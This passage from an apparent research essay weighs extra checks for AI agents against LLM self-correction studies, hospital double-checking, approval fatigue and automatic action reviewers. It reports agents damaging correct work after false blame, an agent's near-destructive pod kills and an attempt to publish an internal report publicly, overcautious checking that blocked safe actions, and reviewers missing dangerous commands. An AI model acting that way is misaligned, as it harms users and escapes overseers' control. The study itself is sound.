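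Stated confidence did not predict which changes would succeed. The network's internal activity just after its first answer was a slightly better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.61. It was much better at predicting which errors the model would catch, so a developer with access to the network might eventually use it to decide when to ask for a second look.

### Right answers changed to wrong ones

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models of the time often failed to improve their reasoning when they reconsidered it without outside feedback. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the models sometimes did worse after reconsidering, but improved when they had reliable feedback. Some earlier successes at self-correction had depended on telling the model which of its answers were wrong, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. *Looping Is Not Reliability*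 (2026) cites a finding by Tyen and colleagues that models could often correct an error when shown where it was, but could not find it themselves.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models reconsider their answers to yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics problems and questions about cause and effect. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. As with doctors, the result depends on how accurate the first answers are. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the second look fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

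change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *as*

The second look therefore does more harm than good when *a* is above *f* / (*f* + *s*). The last column below gives this threshold for six of Zhang's examples.

| Model and task | First answers right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy | Harmful above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 86% | 21% | 1.4% | +1.7 points | 94% |
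| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89% | 35% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17% | 35% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 80% | 48% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causes | 67% | 40% | 3.3% | +11.2 | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causes | 64% | 26% | 3.4% | +7.3 | 89% |

All the figures in the last column are below 95%. If these rates held for conclusions with a calibrated confidence of 95%, asking for a second look would make all six models less accurate, by 0.3 to 16 points. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because a model should overturn its high-confidence answers less often.

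The wording of the instruction also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider their answers to the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it the least. Instructions that pushed the model harder to switch led to more corrections but even more new mistakes.

Zhang also tried to predict whether a revision would help, using information about the first answer that included the model's confidence in it. This comes close to testing confidence as a trigger for a second look. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B was 81% accurate with no revisions, 72% when it revised everything and 86% when it revised only the answers selected this way. But on the questions about causes, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56% to 84%, while the selection rule left it at 56%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, because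 the surviving records can't confirm that every rule was tested on fresh questions.

### Where reconsidering works

Some tasks make it easy for a model to check its own answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that require finding a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. Finding the values is hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check by going through the list. A second attempt eliminated about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74% of its wrong answers on these puzzles and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected only 20% of its wrong answers and changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones.

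Going through the list is much like running a test, because it gives the model a result it didn't have when it first answered. The storage agent can similarly catch a mistake that contradicts its own notes, such as deleting a volume they list as in use. If the notes are out of date, rereading them won't reveal the mistake.

Stronger models may gain less from a second look. Li (2026) reports in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that GPT-3.5, which got 66% of a set of mathematics problems right, fixed 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model that got 94% right fixed only 16.7%. Li proposes that better models make fewer but deeper errors. That may be true, but the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors on 500 problems and fixed five of them, so the difference could easily be chance. Stav and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why their strongest model gained little. It may already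 correct itself while working out its first answer.

### Pushing back without evidence

"Consider the opposite" is a standard instruction in cognitive forcing, and in a debate the opponent argues the opposite side. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last, and in 61.7% of debates both sides ended at 75% or more. Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, even when the researchers had told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

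Each model gave its estimate after writing its own latest speech but before seeing its opponent's, which could explain some overconfidence. It can't easily explain why confidence rose, since the model had seen none of its opponent's speeches at the first estimate and two by the last. The experiment shows that hearing objections doesn't reliably make a model less sure. But the models were estimating their chance of winning an argument for an assigned side, not the chance that a factual conclusion was right, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would become surer that a volume was unused after someone objected.

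Agents often give in when the objection is an accusation. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 14 models complete or inherit correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could find records that supported the work, but could not get the facts that would have settled the matter. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had no replacement for a website's security certificate but still removed the certificate's link to the site, which cut off secure access.

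Mao and colleagues told agents to present new, independently checkable evidence before deleting, rolling back or reversing any verified work. This rule reduced damage from 42% of runs to 13% for the two models they tested. But the experiment included only false accusations, so it didn't measure how often the rule would stop an agent from correcting a real mistake.

### What one fact from outside can do

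An experiment can separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of a second look only if it includes a group that looks again without new information. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a placebo-controlled study of this kind in small coding models. The study attributed the improvement to the failing test, not to seeing the problem again.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) made a similar comparison with much stronger agents. It gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 programming requests in which each request built on the code left by the last. Hidden tests checked whether each piece of work was correct. Without feedback, the agents repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests at the next request, depending on the model. After a single message that verification had failed, with no details, they repaired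 28% to 60%. Starting afresh on the same code without the message did not help.

The average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59% when models received this message after every failure. More detail would probably have helped further. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as repeating the bare message for about three rounds.

False alarms did little harm in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. When they told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, about 98% of the needless repairs left it working. In Mao's experiment, which also used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model damaged nearly half of the correct work. The results probably differ because Cuadron and Gupta's agents could run the code and see that it worked, while Mao's tasks gave the model no way to find out whether its work was correct and often added pressure from a manager or colleague.

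### New evidence that settles little

Running a test doesn't help much if the test is based on the agent's mistake. Cuadron and Gupta's agents usually declared a request finished when their own tests passed, but passing these tests hardly reduced the chance of a hidden error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a hypothetical agent that wrongly believes a program should discard empty fields. A test written by the same agent might well check that the fields are gone, and it would pass.

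A different model can also be a poor check if it sees only what the first model saw. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong, and on average they were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, much as Gemma had confirmed its own wrong answers. The other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Reviewers do far better on short programs with planted bugs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs. Asking them to explain their verdict and propose a fix raised the share of programs labeled correct that they rejected from 10.6% to 16.0%. But many of those programs had real defects, and after Farrag corrected the labels, the increase was only from 3.7% to 5.9%. Some reviewers that seem to turn right answers into wrong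 ones may therefore be finding errors in the labels. Still, when the six models rejected programs with no known defect, 29% of their proposed fixes broke the program or wouldn't run.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave the same reviewers two kinds of evidence. The reviewers judged 122 patches written by GPT-5.4, 90 of them defective. They first saw organized but unchecked notes on what might be missing, and then the results of the official tests.

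| Reviewer | Defects caught with notes | Good patches rejected with notes | Defects caught with test results | Good patches rejected with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With only the notes, GPT-4.1 was almost as likely to reject a good patch as a bad one, but with test results even a small model judged nearly every patch correctly. The same tests had determined which patches counted as defective, so the models effectively had the answers. That near-perfect accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how much evidence can help, and Qwen-2.5-72B fell well short of it with the same results.

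The official tests wouldn't exist for a new task, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write tests, and kept only those that failed before the patch. When such a test still failed after the patch, the patch was defective 82% of the time, and when it passed, the patch was acceptable 30% of the time. Neither result was very informative, because 74% of all the patches were defective and 26% were acceptable. Guo and colleagues still conclude that a failure can justify rejecting a patch but a pass can't justify accepting it.

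For the storage agent, the equivalent of an official test might be the cloud provider's record of every program that has used the volume. A search the agent designs itself is more like a generated test, since it covers only the places the agent thought to look.

### Models and doctors compared

In both the trials of cognitive forcing in doctors and these experiments, reconsidering the same evidence corrected some errors, because a first answer doesn't always use everything the doctor knows or the model has learned. But doctors and models left most of their errors unchanged when they could choose what to revise. The residents in Monteiro's experiment changed only 8% of their diagnoses, and Gemma confirmed two thirds of its wrong answers.

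Doctors may click through a checklist, but the main risk with a model is that it may treat the request for a second look as a hint that it was wrong. In a word game that Stav and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. More forceful prompting would make this problem worse.

The theory of fast and slow reasoning behind cognitive forcing also applies poorly to language models, because nobody has shown that their errors come from fast, intuitive judgements. Many current models already reason at length before they answer. Unlike a hospital, a developer can give the review to a copy of the model that has no memory of doing the work. Kaddour's reviewers were such copies and were still overconfident, so a bias toward the model's own earlier conclusion can't be the whole problem.

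Unlike most of the medical trials, the experiments on models can separate the effect of new evidence from that of thinking again, and they show that new evidence adds much more. But they also lack the direct test of confidence-triggered checking described earlier.

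## What extra checks cost, and what deployed agents show

New evidence often catches errors that a second look misses, but checks take money and time. A check can also raise a false alarm or hold back an action that was right, and a person who has to answer one check has less attention for the next. Hospitals have decades of experience with these drawbacks, because many require two nurses to check a drug dose before giving it.

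### Two nurses for every dose

In an independent double-check, the second nurse works alone to determine the right drug and dose. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by reading out the dose and asking whether it looks right.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of those, but only 36 of the checks were independent. Among the doses that required a double-check, those that received one were not significantly less likely to contain an error. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a figure below 1 means lower odds of an error. Each double-check took 6.4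 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 26% of them. Errors were less likely on the doses they chose to check (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). These results are weak evidence that checks work when people choose them but fail when a rule requires them. The two intervals overlap a good deal, and only 231 doses in the mandatory group lacked a full check, too few for a precise comparison. The nurses also didn't choose at random. They may have double-checked when the ward was quiet and errors were less likely anyway.

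*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using double-checks, but judiciously.

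*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If each double-check took as long as in Westbrook's hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This is a rough estimate, because the error rates and checking times come from different hospitals. The older study also questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

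Nurses can also carry out a check and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had the chance to catch 29 errors at the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the faulty step but didn't notice the error.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to be weak evidence for checking everything rather than only high-stakes decisions. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units that did no double-checking had only 1.65 times the odds, a difference that was not significant, and it is hard to see how checking some drugs could be worse than checking none. More likely, the units checking only high-risk drugs had introduced those checks in response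 to frequent errors, or were better at noticing their errors.

Most of the hospital evidence therefore concerns primed checks, which resemble showing a model its own answer and asking whether it is right. Gemma confirmed 68% of its wrong answers that way. A developer can make a check independent more easily than a hospital can, by hiding the agent's conclusion from the reviewer and providing a different source. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses skip the check when they are busy, when no colleague is free or when they see little risk, a problem that software avoids.

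### False alarms and unneeded tests

Suppose the storage agent runs its configuration search, which is right 90% of the time, on 1,000 conclusions it holds with calibrated 95% confidence. It will get about 140 warnings, 45 real and 95 false. On 1,000 conclusions at 99%, it will get 9 real warnings and 99 false ones. As a calibrated agent becomes more confident, a larger share of its warnings are false, and somebody has to deal with them.

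In medicine, a false alarm can itself cause harm, because the next step may be a biopsy or an operation. The results of extra tests can also mislead whoever reads them. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, studied this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the records of 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain. The model got 28.3% of diagnoses wrong with only the initial information about the patient, 27.5% after one test, and 34.3% after the full set of tests. The error rate may have risen partly because the hospital had never done many of the tests the model asked for, so the model often got no result.

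The model was also bad at deciding when to stop. Its own stopping score had an AUROC of 0.55 for separating right diagnoses from wrong ones, compared with 0.85 for a separate program that Wu and Rus trained to predict the model's errors.

| Who decided when to stop | Tests per patient | Patients diagnosed | Wrong among those diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1.53 | 100% | 30.8% |
| The separate program | 0.68 | 78.8% | 16.9% |

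With the separate program, the agent ordered fewer than half as many tests and made fewer errors, though it handed over about a fifth of the patients. Wu and Rus call these results exploratory because they had seen the correct diagnoses for the evaluation cases during earlier development.

Choosing tests case by case also did well for prostate disease. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (2026) used data on 743 people with suspicious initial results, all of whom had a biopsy. Predictions were best when everyone got two further tests and much worse when nobody did. A policy that chose tests for each patient had the lowest total loss when the loss counted tests as well as wrong predictions. That ranking depends on how heavily the developer weighs a test against a wrong prediction, and the same would be true of an agent's extra checks.

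### A price on every test

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a game in which each medical test has a dollar price. A doctor or a model starts with a short summary, asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A separate model has the case file and reveals only what the player asks for.

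Microsoft's own system has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One, Dr. Challenger, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. Another, Dr. Stewardship, argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors (56 cases) | 20% | $2,963 |
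| OpenAI's o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 82% | $4,735 |
| o3 as a panel, tight budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 86% | $7,184 |

The comparison with the doctors is unfair because they could not look anything up and would normally have referred such cases to specialists. The comparison between versions of o3 is more useful. The panel was slightly more accurate than o3 alone at about 60% of the cost, even though one of its members always pushed for tests that could prove the panel wrong.

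Challenging a confident conclusion can save money if the challenge is a cheap question. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

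But none of the five versions Nori and colleagues compared removed only Dr. Challenger, so the savings may come more from Dr. Stewardship. The benchmark also contains no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often a challenge leads to a false alarm. When a player ordered a test that the original doctors had not done, the second model made up a result consistent with the case, so unneeded tests in the game cost money but are less likely to mislead than unneeded tests in real practice.

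Later results are less favourable. *GraphDx* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested the panel on other cases. With DeepSeek-V3, the panel was accurate but spent $2,460 per case. With the smaller Llama 3.3, its accuracy fell sharply. On real hospital records, the panel with DeepSeek-V3 spent $1,497 per case, and the rival method spent $340. Researchers have little reason to tune a competing system, but the results suggest that a challenger needs a capable model and a firm spending limit.

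The model's fee was a tiny part of these bills, at about $0.15 per case. Software reviews are similarly cheap. In Kaddour's experiment, a bug-finding review cost $0.52 and an ordinary one $0.23, so a company reviewing 1,000 patches a day would pay an extra $290 a day. For most agents, the bigger drawbacks of extra checks are delay, blocked work and the human attention they require.

### When looking things up costs too much

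Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 factual questions, either from memory or after one search. Searching reduced the reward for a right answer, multiplying it by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65 that varied by question. The model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.618, but rescaling the confidence reduced the error to 0.029.

| Policy | Questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
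|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 23% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 58% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61% | 50% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, knowing its rescaled confidence | 65% | 51% | 0.293 |

Searching every time more than doubled accuracy but earned slightly less reward than never searching, largely because even the smallest search penalty took away 35% of the reward. If the penalty had reflected a realistic delay of a second or two, searching every time would probably have earned more.

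Rescaled confidence added little to the average reward, but it helped the model search when the penalty for searching was small and hold back when it was large. Ding and colleagues found that a coding agent without estimates of a file's likely format always tested the format before running its program, however large the penalty for testing, even after training on the reward. Following a routine that ignores such penalties can lead an agent to check too much or too little.

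### Checking nothing, everything or some things

The experiments by Wang and colleagues are closer to the storage case because a wrong action does harm. Agents acted on stored memories in two simulated environments. In ToolSandbox, where agents sent messages and changed settings, the researchers had changed the facts behind many of the memories, so two thirds of the proposed actions would have been harmful. In AppWorld, where agents worked across various apps, about a fifth would have been harmful.

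The researchers compared three policies: never checking, running every usable check within a budget, and running a check only when its expected value exceeded its cost, given how much harm the action could do.

| Environment and policy | Harmful actions | Cost of checks | Cases where an action went ahead | Safe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, no checks | 67% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
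| ToolSandbox, all checks | 24% | 1.98 | 63% | 100% |
| ToolSandbox, chosen checks | 0% | 1.22 | 44% | 100% |
| AppWorld, no checks | 19% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| AppWorld, all checks | 6% | 5.60 | 37% | 55% |
| AppWorld, chosen checks | 8% | 2.09 | 57% | 71% |

The 24% in the second row is surprising because that policy checked everything and still let many harmful actions through. This was probably because it had no proper rule for what to do with the results. It ran the cheapest checks first, and some checks in ToolSandbox were right only 70% of the time. When it ran out of checks, it declined if a fact was still unknown or had no check available. Otherwise it went ahead, without testing whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The policy that chose its checks declined when the remaining risk was too high.

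The policy allowed an action in only 44% of ToolSandbox cases, but most of the proposed actions there were harmful, and it allowed all the safe ones. Excess caution was a clearer problem in AppWorld, where checking everything blocked nearly half of the safe actions and the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 11%. With selective checks, it fell only to 28%. The difference in harm between the two policies, 6% against 8%, is too small to mean much with 100 tasks.

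In another experiment, the researchers ran the ToolSandbox policy with uncalibrated confidence, taken from either the stored memory or the model's own statement. The policy never ran a check, and 66% of cases ended in a harmful action. After the researchers calibrated the confidence on past cases, the same policy let no harmful actions through. A rule that weighs the stakes correctly can still fail to trigger any checks if the confidence estimates it uses are too high.

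The rule also depends on accurate estimates of harm. When Wang and colleagues varied only the size of the loss, keeping the action and memory the same, the policy checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones. At high losses, it let through no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the loss let through 64%. At medium losses, both versions let through 64%, so a developer who labels a serious loss as medium would get almost no added protection.

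### Approving without reading

Many developers rely on a person to approve risky actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they could be critical when a question seemed worth their time.

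Anthropic then ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers might have read more carefully if they had been working on their own projects. Still, the drop within a session suggests that each routine request makes the next approval less valuable.

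Anthropic now has a separate model review each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The review depends on the stakes, not on the agent's confidence. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In the test, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result and doesn't report how often the reviewer blocks safe commands by mistake. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

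### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used agents, mostly between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval before an action in only 11%.

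This is consistent with agents checking when they are in doubt, since harder tasks should leave an agent less sure. But the logs don't include the agent's confidence, and we can't tell from them whether it stopped at the right moments. An agent that asked ten sensible questions about a program's design but none about a deletion would look careful in these figures.

New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. This takes less attention, but an interruption may come too late to stop an action that takes effect immediately.

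The share of actions that can't be undone may be the most useful number for a developer. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built by Anthropic's customers, about 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Requiring a check before every such action would affect about one action in 125, so even a fairly slow check might be practical.

A model made these classifications. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the results may differ for other kinds of work. Reversibility can also depend on how the agent carries out an action, as it did in the Railway incident.

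### What incident reports leave out

Agents can do a lot of damage, as the deletion at Railway showed. Anthropic describes a near miss on its own systems. During a long session, its agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automatic reviewer caught the commands before they ran. In another session, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead.

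Neither account reports how confident the agent was before it acted. If the Railway agent was only 60% sure, a rule requiring extra checks when an agent is unsure would have stopped it, and the case would not be evidence against such rules.

Even a record that an agent was 95% confident before a wrong deletion would not show that it was overconfident. At that confidence, a perfectly calibrated agent would make, on average, one wrong deletion for every nineteen correct ones, and even a hundred incident reports would leave out the correct ones. To check the agent's calibration, a company would have to record its confidence before every deletion and audit a random sample.

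Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is a little more relevant because it covers more than known accidents. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose which system to use, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The figures also don't include the model's confidence.

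### Pricing the checks in the outage

The storage case shows how a developer might use such losses. As before, a wrong deletion loses 1,000 and abstaining loses 100. If a person would need 100 minutes to fix the outage, each minute of delay loses 1. The agent's calibrated confidence is 95%.

The quickest check is a read-only query for the last time a program wrote to the volume. Assume it takes six seconds, catches 80% of the volumes that are in use and never flags an unused one. If it finds no recent write, the chance of error falls from 5% to about 1%. The agent can also copy the volume before deleting it, but the copy must go to another account because this one is full. Assume the copy takes five minutes of the same limited time and reduces the loss from a wrong deletion to 50, the time needed to restore the data.

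| Step | Loss from delay | Worth at 95% | Worth after a reassuring query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the last write | 0.1 | 36 | |
| Copy the volume elsewhere | 5 | 47.5 | 9.9 |
| Search the configuration files | 10 | 31 | 0 |
| Ask a person who checks properly | 30 | 45 | 9.4 |
| Detach the volume for an hour | 60 | at most 45 | at most 9.4 |

The agent should always run the query, which is worth the six seconds it takes up to a confidence of about 99.99%. It should nearly always make the copy too. After a reassuring query, the copy is worth five minutes unless the remaining chance of error is below about 0.5%. By the rule of thumb for audits, a developer would need about 570 error-free deletions to be sure the chance is that low. The copy would be harder to justify for a very large volume that took hours to copy.

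Once the query and the copy are done, the expected loss from deleting is about 0.5, and no other step in the table is worth its delay. The agent needs to ask a person only if the query finds a recent write, or if the query or the copy fails. Asking only in those cases also protects the person's attention. If people approve as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the value of asking them falls from 45 to about 6, well below its cost of 30. Detaching the volume is too slow during an outage, but it would be a sensible routine for clearing out old volumes when nothing is broken.

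If the agent can't run the query or make a copy, and has only the configuration search, the search is worth doing when the agent's calibrated confidence is between about 56% and 98%. If a wrong deletion would be ten times as harmful, the range rises to about 93% to 99.8%. Below 93%, the agent should then hand the decision to a person without searching, so the search is useful only when the agent is already confident.
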